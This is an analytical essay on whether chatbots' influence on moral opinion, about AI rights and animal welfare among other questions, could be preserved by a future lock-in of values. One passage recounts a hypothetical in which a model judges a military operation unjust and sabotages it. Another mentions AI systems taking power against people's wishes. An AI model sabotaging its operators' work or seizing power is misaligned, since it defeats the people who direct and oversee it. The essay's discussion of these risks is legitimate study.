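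Karnofsky considers three ways in which such competition might end. The first to develop AI that automates research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress within months. The major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements might prove too hard to attack. If none of these happened, he thinks competition could still make the future predictable by filling it with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, but chatbots' influence on opinion would have little to do with that outcome. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to face alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Its rule might therefore not last for ever, but a moral view that lasted a billion years would still count as persistent.

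### Lock-in escape velocity

Permanent control might not require any of these technologies at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can guarantee their hold on power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such steps, the regime would have lasted for more than 10,000 years.

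The argument depends on each step being safer than the one before. For illustration, if every step has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps, and it will certainly fail eventually. But if the chance of failure halves with each step, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. Earlier rulers entrenched themselves too, but they grew old and their successors quarrelled, so their risks did not keep falling. The mechanisms above are reasons to think the risks might fall in future.

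If MacAskill is right, an opinion that survived only until the first step could have a lasting effect, even if it faded long before anyone could build an AGI to enforce a constitution. He suggests the American founders may already have taken such a step. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligent AI and the resulting institutions enforce them.

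MacAskill also expects people to try to entrench their values. Anyone who values anything has a reason to want power to protect it, and might think it irresponsible to risk leaving the future to fascists. He gives historical examples of people who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Other examples support him less well. Mary I of England burned Protestants, but within a few years her sister Elizabeth was executing Catholics. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia but lost power after less than four years, and most Cambodians are Buddhists today. The examples show that people often try to entrench their values, but not that they usually succeed.

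The same process could favour openness. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of protected reflection could lead to a longer one, just as a short period of entrenchment could lead to longer entrenchment. If so, a temporary rise in support for open debate might have more lasting effects than a temporary rise in concern for fish.

### Why society might stay open

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. Some of the technologies may be impossible or centuries away. Hanson mainly doubts the takeover. He argues that the only plausible route to one in MacAskill's book is for an AI to become more capable than all of humanity combined very quickly, and he has long been sceptical of such scenarios.

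People who could make their society's values permanent might choose not to. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator could give up power or reflect at length, but he thinks someone who never has to answer an opponent is less likely to reflect well. Karnofsky describes a future of "true dynamism", in which people deliberately protect diversity and even some randomness.

Karnofsky also suggests that openness may not last by itself, because an open society can close at any time and, once closed even for a few years, may never reopen. If an open society had a one in a thousand chance of closing each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of closing within a thousand years. To avoid this, it would have to restrict what later generations could do, which is itself a mild form of lock-in. Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to protect reflection or limit competition would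 also be strong enough to impose its own values.

If chatbots helped persuade people that debate should stay open, and their society then permanently guaranteed open debate, that influence would last. The guarantee would not preserve the chatbots' effect on any particular opinion. Concern for fish, for example, could rise and fall as before.

### A race between fading and lock-in

A simple model, which is an illustration and not taken from the works discussed here, can show how much depends on timing. In this model, a shift in opinion fades at a steady rate μ, which is about 0.69 divided by its half-life in years. Lock-in has the same chance λ of happening each year and preserves whatever remains of the shift at that point.

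After *t* years, a fraction e^(−μ*t*) of the shift remains. The probability that lock-in comes at that moment, and not before, is proportional to λe^(−λ*t*). To find the average fraction that survives, multiply the two and add up the results over all future times:

∫ λe^(−λ*t*) × e^(−μ*t*) d*t* = λ / (λ + μ)

How much of the shift survives depends on the relative speeds of fading and lock-in. If they are equally fast, half of the shift survives on average. The table uses half-lives similar to those measured in experiments and surveys, with two possible values for the yearly chance of lock-in.

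| Half-life of the shift | Average fraction preserved if λ is 5% a year | If λ is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 3.5 months | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 59% | 22% |
| 70 years | 83% | 50% |

The result differs far more between the first and third rows than between the two columns. With a half-life of a month, nearly all of the 0.6 per cent comes from the small chance of lock-in within the first few months. In most possible futures, the shift would be gone long before lock-in and would have no long-run effect.

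The result also has to be multiplied by the counterfactual share. Suppose opinion on a law to protect fish shifts by 5 percentage points, with a half-life of 20 years. If λ is 5 per cent and 30 per cent of the shift is due to chatbots, the expected effect at lock-in is

5 × 0.59 × 0.30 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

This could be important if a majority decided what became permanent. If support at that time were equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, an extra 0.9 points would have a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing which view had the majority.

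The 30 per cent must be the share of the shift that, at the moment of lock-in, would not have happened without chatbots. This could be much lower than the share today. If chatbots bring forward a change that would have happened by 2040 anyway, they may account for all of the shift in 2030 but none of it by 2045, even if everyone they persuaded still holds the new view.

### How soon lock-in might come

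Nobody publishes a forecast of λ, so forecasts of AGI have to serve as a rough guide. In August 2025 MacAskill cited figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, on one definition of AGI. The first figure implies a chance of about 7 per cent a year until 2045. If AGI has not arrived by then, the second implies only about 1.5 per cent a year for the rest of the century. The forecast therefore implies a substantial chance of AGI within a decade, and a one in ten chance that it will take more than 75 years or never happen.

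MacAskill also put the chance of an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research) starting within ten years at more than one in three, or at least 4 per cent a year. In November 2026 his colleague Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought that the recent evidence for earlier AGI is also evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely. People who share Hanson's scepticism would choose a much lower figure.

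But even after AGI arrives, someone would still have to want to lock in society's values and have enough power to do it. Suppose there is only an even chance that anyone ever will, and that if someone does, it cannot happen in the next ten years and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year after that. The delay reduces the surviving fraction of a shift with a 20-year half-life from 59 to 42 per cent, and the even chance halves it to 21 per cent. The expected effect of the 5-point shift then falls from 0.9 to 0.3 points. If the shift's half-life is one month, practically none of it survives the ten-year delay.

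An early lock-in does not always strengthen the argument, because it also gives chatbots less time to change opinion. In the AI tutor example, lock-in after ten years would preserve a rise of 1.7 points in average concern for fish, compared with 10 points after sixty years. The model does not include this effect because it starts after opinion has shifted.

### Where the model goes wrong

Shifts in opinion rarely fade at a steady rate. The table's 3.5-month half-life comes from the longest follow-up of people persuaded by an AI, in which 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained after about ten months. If those 1.9 points then fade with a half-life of 20 years and λ is 5 per cent, about 1.1 points would survive until lock-in, or nearly 9 per cent of the original shift, compared with 2 per cent in the table. So for short conversations, how quickly the remainder fades, which is unknown, matters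 more than how much disappears in the first month.

In the model, influence also happens only once. If new models keep renewing the effect on users, its chance of becoming permanent depends mainly on how quickly developers abandon the view. Suppose developers have a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it each year, and users' opinions then return to normal within months. With λ at 5 per cent, there is about a one in three chance that lock-in comes while the chatbots are still expressing the view. The effect could therefore have a fair chance of becoming permanent even if its half-life in each user were only a month.

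Some shifts grow instead of fading, for instance because supporters recruit others or because a new law makes the view seem normal. In the formula, growth is a negative value of μ. If a shift grows by 1 per cent a year and λ is 5 per cent, it will on average be 25 per cent larger at lock-in than at the start. If its growth rate is λ or higher, the formula gives an infinite result. No more than 100 per cent of people can hold a view, so growth cannot stay steady indefinitely.

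The model's most doubtful assumption may be that lock-in happens independently of what people believe. A public that wanted to keep its options open might prevent lock-in, while one that thought its opponents evil might hurry to make its own victory permanent. In the second case, lock-in would be most likely when feelings were unusually strong. A short-lived moral panic would then have a much better chance of being preserved than the model predicts from the panic's half-life. Some people's opinions may also affect lock-in far more than others', so a change in the national average could have no effect if the views of the people who made the decision stayed the same.

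### Whether later advisers would erase the effect

Even if a shift in opinion survived until shortly before lock-in, the AI systems of that time might change people's views again. They would be far more capable than today's chatbots, and people would consult them about what to make permanent. A sceptic could argue that opinion at lock-in will therefore depend on those systems, regardless of what chatbots said in 2026. On this view, the later influence "screens off" the earlier one, as philosophers put it, meaning that once we know the later influence, knowing the earlier one doesn't help us predict the final opinion.

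This objection is persuasive for beliefs about facts. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, Stefan Torges expects that people would soon defer to much more accurate AI systems on factual matters, because those systems would repeatedly turn out to be right and people who deferred early would do better than those who didn't. Little of a present-day chatbot's influence on factual beliefs would then remain. If it gives someone a false belief about whether fish feel pain, a better adviser will probably correct it, and if the belief is true, the adviser would have taught it to them anyway.

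Torges argues that values are different. If an AI simulated a person's future and told them that after enough reflection they would value only a particular crystalline structure, hearing this would not be enough to make them value it. They could ask an AI to decide for them, but they would still have to choose which AI to ask. One might act on their current values, another on those they would reach after reflection, and a third on the moral truth, if there is one. Torges thinks that no AI could settle which of these was right for them, so they would have to choose with the values they already had. Earlier chatbots could have influenced those values.

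He also thinks that real changes in values take roughly a lifetime, because they require experience and practice. If so, a fast transition to AGI weakens the objection. If lock-in followed AGI within a few years, most people would reach it with much the same values as before. A slower transition would give the new advisers time to teach a whole generation.

The sceptic can reply that opinions don't need to change so thoughtfully. AI systems can already move people's views on a policy by more than 10 points in under half an hour. Most of that effect fades within months, but even a brief effect would be enough if lock-in came the next day. Whoever controlled the advisers at that moment might override years of earlier influence. But this would happen only if the advisers tried to change their users' minds. An adviser that faithfully carried out its users' wishes would have the opposite effect,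 helping them act on the values they already had.

Obedient advisers would preserve people's mistakes as well. In the comments on the forum post *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant estimated a chance of well over 50 per cent that people would absorb bad ideas and then ask their AIs to make the resulting beliefs or values permanent. Another guessed 10 per cent for failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10 per cent for failures that are harder to avoid. Neither gave much evidence, but both evidently thought an AI might carry out such a request without correcting the person who made it.

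Early influence could also affect which advisers people choose. Someone might prefer an adviser that responds to their opinions as their earlier assistant did, whether by setting out objections or by agreeing. Early experience could affect what the public tolerates too. MacAskill and Davidson describe one future in which people criticise leading companies for letting customers train the ethical limits out of a model, and another in which hardly anyone objects. Advisers at the time of lock-in could behave very differently in these two futures, even if the technology was identical.

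An indirect effect of this kind could be larger than the direct one. Suppose later advisers erase 80 per cent of the 0.9-point direct effect calculated earlier, leaving about 0.2 points. Suppose also that today's chatbots make society 2 percentage points more likely to choose advisers that take animals seriously, and that such advisers would increase support for protecting fish by 20 points. The expected indirect effect is then 0.4 points, about twice what remains of the direct one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured whether using one AI system changes which one people choose years later. The closest evidence is the experiment on X, where a few weeks on an algorithmic feed changed which accounts some users followed.

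The indirect route has its own weakness, because it may have to pass through many generations of AI systems. If each generation keeps 90 per cent of the previous one's influence on the next choice of adviser, only about 12 per cent remains after twenty generations. At the present rate of release, twenty generations could take less than ten years. Early influence would be more likely to last if it first helped to establish a law or a firm public expectation about how AI advisers should behave, because neither would have to be renewed with every new model.

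## Which moral questions and whose opinions are most open to lasting influence

A law or a firm public expectation is easier to establish on some moral questions than on others. Most American adults have heard arguments about abortion for decades and made up their minds long ago, but few people have ever argued about whether it is wrong to delete an AI system. Someone who will later vote on that question may first encounter it in a conversation with a chatbot.

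### What makes a question open

Chatbots should have the largest effect where people have weak views or none. In the American election experiments, they moved people much further on a Massachusetts ballot measure than on the choice of president. But an opinion that is easy to change will probably be just as easy to change back. A lasting effect therefore requires an opinion that is easy to change when people first discuss it with a chatbot but becomes firm soon afterwards.

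Organised opponents can reverse a shift before that happens. Churches, parties and campaign groups on both sides of the abortion debate answer every new argument, so a chatbot's contribution is one message among thousands. Where no such groups exist, a chatbot meets no opposition but also has nobody to keep promoting its view. British disapproval of slavery, for example, achieved little until people organised. Chatbots probably have the best chance of lasting influence on questions about which groups will soon form, with members whose first opinions came partly from chatbots.

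A shift also matters more if opinion soon becomes law or habit. If half of a shift disappears every three and a half months, about two thirds of it remains for a vote two months later, which could be enough to decide a close result. Almost none of it remains for a vote five years later.

Finally, early influence on a moral question lasts longer if later evidence will not settle it. For example, research may one day show whether fish feel pain, but no experiment will show how much that pain matters compared with the pleasure people get from eating fish.

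Abortion meets this last condition, since much of the disagreement is not about facts, but it does badly on the first two. Hardly anyone in the panel survey discussed earlier lastingly changed their view on abortion in cases of rape. The large rise in support for legal abortion since 2010 shows that opinion on an entrenched question can still move a long way. But so many other things influence opinion on abortion that most of any change would probably happen without chatbots.

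### The moral status of AI systems

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Many people think that anything capable of subjective experience has moral status, which is why debates about AI rights usually begin with consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in any current chatbot.

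How many people appear to believe that AI is conscious depends heavily on the question asked. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* describes a survey covering more than 70 countries, in which 36.3 per cent of people said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Because the question combines two experiences, some of these people may only have found a chatbot sympathetic. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes a survey of 300 Americans, most of whom attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, though perhaps because people who sense a mind in it enjoy using it.

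People who say an AI has "some" consciousness may think it has very little. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants were asked about imaginary future systems that nobody could distinguish from humans. On average, participants thought these systems would be about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

Even fewer people want AI systems to have rights. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted in June, 77 per cent of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 per cent weren't sure. These results are compatible, because a person can think that ChatGPT has some subjective experience and still regard it as a tool.

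The published results don't show how firmly voters held their views, so the majority of 77 per cent may not mean that opinion has settled. Support for AI rights was 11 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that neither party has adopted the issue. Support was higher, at 21 per cent, among people aged 18 to 29, who are also the adults most likely to change their views permanently.

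Opinion on AI consciousness is less open to influence in some parts of the world. In CIP's survey, 93 to 100 per cent of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that they would always see AI as a well-oiled machine and did not believe in its consciousness, compared with 19 to 22 per cent in Southern Europe. CIP suggests that disbelief is often a shared cultural norm, whereas belief tends to come from personal experience. If so, chatbots may influence people much more easily where no such norm exists.

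Experts expect the issue to become contentious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 of them on computer systems capable of subjective experience, and about 50 answered each question. Their median forecast was that 60 per cent of citizens would believe such systems existed ten years after the first one was created. They expected 50 per cent to support basic protection from harm for these systems and 30 per cent to support further civil rights. The median probability that digital rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics was 37.5 per cent, but the middle half of the answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. The parties have not yet taken sides, but these forecasts suggest that they may soon do so.

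### What AI systems say about themselves

Chatbots have an unusual kind of influence on the debate over AI rights, because they are its subject and also take part in it. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that people might become more willing to give AI systems rights if the systems claimed to be conscious and to deserve rights. They expect that close relationships between people and AI could have a similar effect.

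Some evidence supports the first step. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) tested which features of a model's text make the model seem conscious. People attributed more consciousness to models that reflected on their own thinking or expressed emotion, and less to those that emphasised factual knowledge. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, reports similar effects from autobiographical remarks and phrases like "I might be wrong". A developer could therefore change how conscious a model seems to users by changing its style, even if the model makes no claims about consciousness.

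Most developers want their models to deny being conscious, or at least not to claim it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) describes preventing such claims as a central aim of training, partly because they can reinforce users' delusions. Long emotional conversations can make that training less effective. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These users were not typical, and all had misunderstood whether the chatbot was sentient.

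Chatbots might therefore push most users towards disbelief and the small minority who are attached to them towards belief. Average opinion would hardly change, but the two groups would be further apart. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* also found signs of a split, since many participants rated the most advanced systems very low and many others rated them very high.

Those participants only imagined their encounters with AI, and rating a passage of text differs from using an assistant for a year. To measure lasting influence, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants that deny being conscious, claim to be conscious or say that nobody knows. They would then have to ask about AI rights months after participants stopped using the assistants.

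### How early norms on AI rights could persist

An early decision to treat AI systems purely as property would lead companies to build their businesses on owning and copying them. Those companies would then have a reason to defend the decision, because they would lose money if the law later allowed AI systems to refuse work. Rights could be equally hard to withdraw. An AI system that could own property could pay for political campaigns, and one that could vote might vote against losing that right. Since software is easy to copy, AI voters could soon outnumber humans.

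Habits could also last without laws to support them. In CIP's survey, 54 per cent of people found AI companions acceptable for the lonely, and 11 per cent would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Whether children find the idea of AI rights natural or absurd may depend on whether their families treat an AI as a friend or use it as a search engine. Developers also train new models partly on text by and about older ones, so the way today's models describe themselves could influence how later models describe themselves.

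Better evidence might not correct an early mistake about whether a machine is conscious. Shevlin, in *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, argues that the science of consciousness offers no clear criteria for settling the question. To the extent that society settles it, he expects this to happen through changes in public attitudes as people form closer relationships with AI. If he is right, influences on those attitudes have more lasting effects than they would if scientists could answer the question.

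However, science may eventually find such criteria, perhaps with the help of much more capable AI. People would probably listen, since participants in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* gave higher ratings when experts endorsed a system's consciousness. A strong expert consensus could undo much of the chatbots' early influence, but people would still have to decide which rights a conscious machine should have.

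The prominence of the issue is another reason for doubt, since the study of American referendums found that laws on prominent subjects were less persistent than others. If AI rights become one of the main disputes in politics, each side will have many chances to reverse the other's victories. Rules that few people notice, such as a company's policy on what its models may say about themselves, might last longer.

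### What language models think of animals

Opinions about animals are much more settled on some questions than on others. Eating meat is a firm habit for most people, and a large industry and many charities already campaign over how farms treat animals. Hardly anyone has considered whether settlers should take wild animals to other planets, where trillions of them might suffer as wild animals do on Earth. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, a forum post addressed to people who expect AI to transform the world soon, describes taking wild animals to other planets as a bigger long-run danger than factory farming. Chatbots could probably influence opinion on that question more easily than they could change what people eat.

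Writers disagree about current models' attitudes to animals. The forum post's writer finds today's models "remarkably in favor of animal welfare". Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a 2025 study by Jotautaitė and colleagues, which found that leading models show speciesist bias, meaning they give animals less consideration because of their species. Both could be right, because a model can agree that cruelty is wrong and still ignore the welfare of fish when someone asks about a fish farm.

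Kim and colleagues asked three small models and 500 people to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. The models rated animals 4.04 on average, well below the human average of 6.25. The models and the people gave nearly the same ratings to chatbots and other technology.

The low rating for animals seems to be a side effect of safety training. It rose to 5.59 when Kim and colleagues reversed the effect of that training, and to 7.54 when they altered the models to assert their own consciousness. A developer who trains a model to deny having a mind could therefore unintentionally change what it tells users about animals too.

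The same alteration raised the rating for technology from 1.88 to 6.82, so the models had started to attribute minds to almost everything. The result therefore doesn't show that models which claim to be conscious judge animals better. Ratings of minds also don't measure moral concern, and the leading chatbots run on much larger models, which may respond differently to training.

### Two routes from AI to animals

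An AI system's attitude to animals could affect the distant future by changing human opinion or by guiding what later AI systems do. Either can happen without the other. A fisheries system that quietly chose less painful methods would help fish without changing anyone's mind. If a chatbot persuaded a million people to care about fish, and a company then replaced it with a model indifferent to them, the chatbot would have changed only human opinion.

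Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue mainly from AI's direct effects on animals. They expect future AI systems to advise on farm policy, manage wildlife and make countless other decisions involving animals. If those systems were indifferent to suffering, they could cause enormous harm that the people using them might never see. Because very few researchers work on this, Brazilek and Tidmarsh think additional work is exceptionally valuable.

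The direct route works only if later systems inherit the concern, and in the paper's own experiment much of it faded during further training. The concern was stronger when the training documents described compassion as something that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop than when they discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. Linking a value to a model's idea of itself may therefore strengthen that value, though the experiment used only one small model.

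Human opinion also affects the direct route, because companies respond to their customers. One worry in the forum post is that people will complain if assistants keep pressing the case for animals, and that companies will then train models to be indifferent to animals. Companies might face fewer such complaints if chatbots first made users more sympathetic to animals. They have less reason to remove a model's views on more abstract questions, such as infinite ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes of infinite value), because hardly anyone would complain about those.

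Training a model to be indifferent to animals could also have wider effects. The post describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 harmless statements about a person's life, such as having moved to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd. The statements were true of Hitler, and the model began to act like him. A model trained to dismiss animals might likewise learn a broader lesson, perhaps that it should copy the opinions of the average American in 2026 instead of reasoning about ethics. The post presents this as a hypothesis that experiments could test.

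### The doubt about a transformed world

The same post gives reasons to think that neither route will matter much for animals. According to the post, most people like meat but dislike factory farms, and advanced technology will probably be able to produce meat without a brain attached. If so, farming will become humane or disappear whatever today's chatbots say. A chatbot's influence on opinions about farming could then last for a million years. But in the significance, persistence and contingency framework, its significance would be close to zero, because there would be no factory farms left for those opinions to affect.

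The writer also expects humans, or beings descended from them, to dominate the future. The writer thinks a future with flourishing humans and hardly any animals, none of them suffering, would be at least 90 per cent as good as one in which today's animals flourish too. On that view, preventing disasters for humans would usually be worth far more than improving attitudes to animals. People who give animals much greater moral weight would disagree.

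One reply is that a foolish rule made early could survive the transformation. The post itself mentions that someone might ban major changes to food early on and then lock in the ban, which would keep factory farms open after they were no longer useful. Public opinion at the time of the ban could matter a great deal.

The doubt also applies more strongly to narrow opinions than to broad ones. A belief about the proper size of a fish tank will be useless in a world without fish farms, while a belief that suffering matters whoever experiences it could still affect how people treat conscious machines or wild animals on other planets. The forum post suggests prioritizing agreement that a rich society should take animals seriously over getting people to become vegan now. People can agree to this without giving anything up, but such a principle may also be the first they abandon when it requires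 a sacrifice.

Some people working on AI safety think the problem will solve itself, because some humans care about animals, so an AI that shared human values would care about them too. A commenter on the post thought this was probably correct but didn't want to rely on such a brief argument when so much was at stake.

### The public and the people who decide

The number of people whose opinions matter depends on how a society makes the decision. Suppose everyone in a country uses the same assistant, and it makes each person 0.6 percentage points more likely to support a law protecting fish. If the country holds a referendum, and support would otherwise be equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, the chance that the law passes rises by 3 percentage points. If a committee of nine decides by majority vote, and each member would otherwise have an independent, even chance of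 supporting the law, the chance rises by about 1.5 points.

The two effects are of similar size, even though the committee has only nine members. In a country of 100 million voters, the assistant's influence on each member would therefore matter several million times as much as its influence on each voter. A specialised assistant that only officials used could have as much effect as a chatbot with a very large audience.

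A committee member may be harder to influence than a voter. Officials hear from advisers and lobbyists, have public records to defend, and in many cases are well past the age at which people most often change their views. The persuasion experiments recruited ordinary adults, so they can't show how an AI affects a minister who consults it every day. But a decision-maker's new opinion only has to last until the decision, so a shift with a half-life of a few months might be enough.

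MacAskill and Davidson think AI advisers could greatly influence leaders. They ask readers to imagine AI systems as the closest advisers to Churchill when he refused to negotiate with Hitler after the fall of France, or to Gorbachev when he refused to use force to hold the Soviet Union together. The examples show how much can depend on one person's judgment, but both men resisted strong pressure from people around them, which suggests that some leaders are hard to sway.

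Developers are another small group with great influence, and their opinions on AI differ from the public's. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who worked in AI research or industry and 212 who did not, mostly in Europe. Only 32 per cent of the AI workers strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The two groups' answers differed significantly on every statement they rated. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, so the exact figures are unreliable.

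Most of the AI workers used chatbots or coding models in their jobs, while fewer than 30 per cent of the others used any AI at work. Developers may therefore be among the people most exposed to their own products' views, though they know more about how those products work. An AI that slightly changed the opinions of the few people who write a model specification could affect the next model, which many more people would then use.

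Public opinion still limits what these groups can do. An elected government that gave rights to AI systems when three quarters of voters opposed it would probably lose power, and its successor could repeal the law. Influence on a small group is likely to last longest where the public has no strong opinion or never hears about the decision.

### Who holds power

Human opinion matters much less if AI systems take power against people's wishes. Even if everyone had come to care about fish, the future would then depend mainly on the values of the AI systems in control. MacAskill and Davidson think that work on AI character could still improve such a future, because some of the intended values might survive in systems that were otherwise out of control. This influence would come entirely through the direct route, rather than through changes in human opinion.

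Human opinion could have an effect earlier, by changing the chance that AI systems gain power. People who trust AI systems or believe they deserve political rights might give them more authority. This might lead to a peaceful partnership or make it easier for a dangerous system to take over. Opinions about the moral status of AI could therefore matter even in some futures where human opinion later has no influence.

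If a few people control the most powerful AI systems, their opinions are the ones that matter. A shift in public opinion matters most if power stays widely shared, for instance through elections or an equal division of resources. In the previous section's example, a 5-point shift in support for protecting fish had an expected effect of 0.3 points at lock-in. If power had only a 40 per cent chance of staying widely shared, and the shift had no effect otherwise, the expected effect would fall to 0.12 points.

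| Condition | Why it matters | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| People have weak views or none | A conversation can change their opinion more | Mostly met for AI moral status and for wild animals on other planets; not met for abortion or eating meat |
| No organised side pushes back | Fewer opposing messages cancel the effect | Met for AI rights in the United States, where neither party stands out, but perhaps not for long; not met for farming or abortion |
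| Opinion soon becomes law or habit | The shift has less time to fade | Uncertain for AI rights, although companies already train models in how to describe themselves |
| Later evidence will not settle the question | Nobody can simply correct an early mistake | Met for AI consciousness if Shevlin is right; research may settle whether fish feel pain, but not how much it matters |
| The people who decide use the AI | A few conversations can affect a rule for everyone | Met for many developers; the effect on political leaders is unmeasured |
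| Humans keep power and share it widely | Otherwise public opinion decides little | True of democracies today; uncertain after AGI |

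## Whether the effect can be predicted and should be sought

A chatbot could meet all these conditions and still give its developer no reason to act. Suppose its answers about AI consciousness were certain to shape the law for a million years, but nobody could tell whether the result would be good or bad. Changing the answers would then alter the law without making it predictably better, just as bumping MacAskill's roulette table changes the winning number without making it any better.

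If a lasting effect does an amount of good *V* with probability *p*, and otherwise does equal harm, then

expected benefit = (2*p* − 1) × *V*

When *p* is 0.5, the expected benefit is zero, however large *V* is. When *p* is 0.51, the expected benefit is 2 per cent of *V*, which could still be enormous if the effect lasted a million years. But when *p* is 0.49, the expected harm is just as large, which is a reason to do the opposite. Hardly any evidence available today could distinguish 0.51 from 0.49.

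A developer who hoped to help animals would have to predict three steps correctly. Opinion would have to move in the intended direction, society's decisions would have to follow opinion, and those decisions would have to do good. If each step independently has an 80 per cent chance of going as planned and otherwise reverses the effect, the developer has about a 61 per cent chance of getting the intended effect. The expected benefit is then about 22 per cent of what it would be if every step were certain.

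The first step has the most evidence, since people in the persuasion experiments moved, on average, towards the position the chatbot argued for. The last step can fail even when people's values improve. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing future suffering, points out that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness. If most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, greater concern for animals could therefore increase suffering.

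People would still disagree about which events were good even if they could forecast them perfectly. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). Totalists judge a population by its total welfare, so they might favor a world with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Critical-level theorists think an extra life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold, so they might think that world is worse than an empty one.

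### How influence could misfire

Promoting a view can strengthen its opponents. The Center on Long-Term Risk post gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaigning against gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. The post predicts less backlash against causes like concern for animals, because most people who disagree with them don't feel harmed by them and don't campaign for the opposite. That seems right for wild animals but wrong for farmed animals, because a large industry has money at stake in farming.

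MacAskill and Davidson imagine a backlash against an AI itself. A company trains a model with an admirable character, and the armed forces adopt it. The model reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. In a second version, the model has an equally good character but also follows clear rules, written with help from both parties, about when it will assist the military. It helps with the operation, and the armed forces continue to use it.

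People can also come to associate a view with whoever promotes it. In the experiments by Macy and colleagues, chance largely determined which party took up a new issue. If concern for fish rose by 6 points in one party because its members trusted a chatbot, and fell by 6 points in an equally large party because its members didn't, the average would not change. But any law protecting fish would then be at risk whenever power changed hands. MacAskill and Davidson add that if an AI appears to reflect the values of a single company or country, its own government might nationalise the company and foreign governments might threaten conflict.

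The third danger is that chatbots will persuade the public of a false view. For example, developers have to decide how their models will answer questions about machine consciousness before anyone knows whether machines are conscious. People may mistreat billions of conscious beings if chatbots wrongly persuade them that machines feel nothing, or make real sacrifices for machines that feel nothing if chatbots wrongly persuade them of the opposite. A false opinion does more harm the longer it lasts, so a developer needs better evidence for a view it expects to become permanent than for one it could correct in the next model.

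### Christiano's objection

Another objection would apply even if the effect could be predicted. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed attempts to make people care more about animals, God, other people or their ancestors, in the hope that the change would spread and eventually affect how society uses its resources. He thought this was far-fetched, but his main claim was that it would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

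A later forum post, *Considerations for growing the pie*, quotes several of his reasons for restraint. People with different values can use their resources to make the total "pie" larger or to get a larger share for their own ends. Everyone would prefer that everyone made the pie larger. Suppose one group trains a chatbot to promote concern for fish, and an equally large group trains another to promote indifference. Opinion stays where it was, and both groups have wasted money they could have spent on something they both wanted, such as curing diseases.

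Each group would still gain by campaigning if the other did not, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Christiano approaches the dilemma by asking whether you should betray a perfect copy of yourself made a few seconds ago. The copy reasons as you do and will presumably make the same choice, so you do better by cooperating. He then asks how long the copy would have to live independently before betrayal made sense. He concludes from such cases that he should often cooperate even without a realistic hope that the other side will return the favour, and he thinks the reasoning may apply even more strongly to groups. Its application to rival campaigners is doubtful, because they often reason very differently from each other, and one company's restraint may be weak evidence of what its competitors will do.

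Christiano's other reasons don't depend on decision theory. Altruists need help from people who don't share all their values, and are more likely to get it if they aren't trying to change the future at those people's expense. He also gives some weight to what others would want after careful thought, even where he would want something else. He adds that people who gain influence may turn out to be wrong, so giving power to your friends is more like empowering well-meaning equals who will go on disagreeing about important things than like empowering the champions of truth.

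### What advocates reply

The Center on Long-Term Risk post disputes the claim that spreading values is zero-sum. Values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and turning an egoist into an altruist does little harm to other people. The post also compares advocacy with politics, where groups promote their priorities and then compromise in parliament, which may not be the best possible arrangement but works fairly well.

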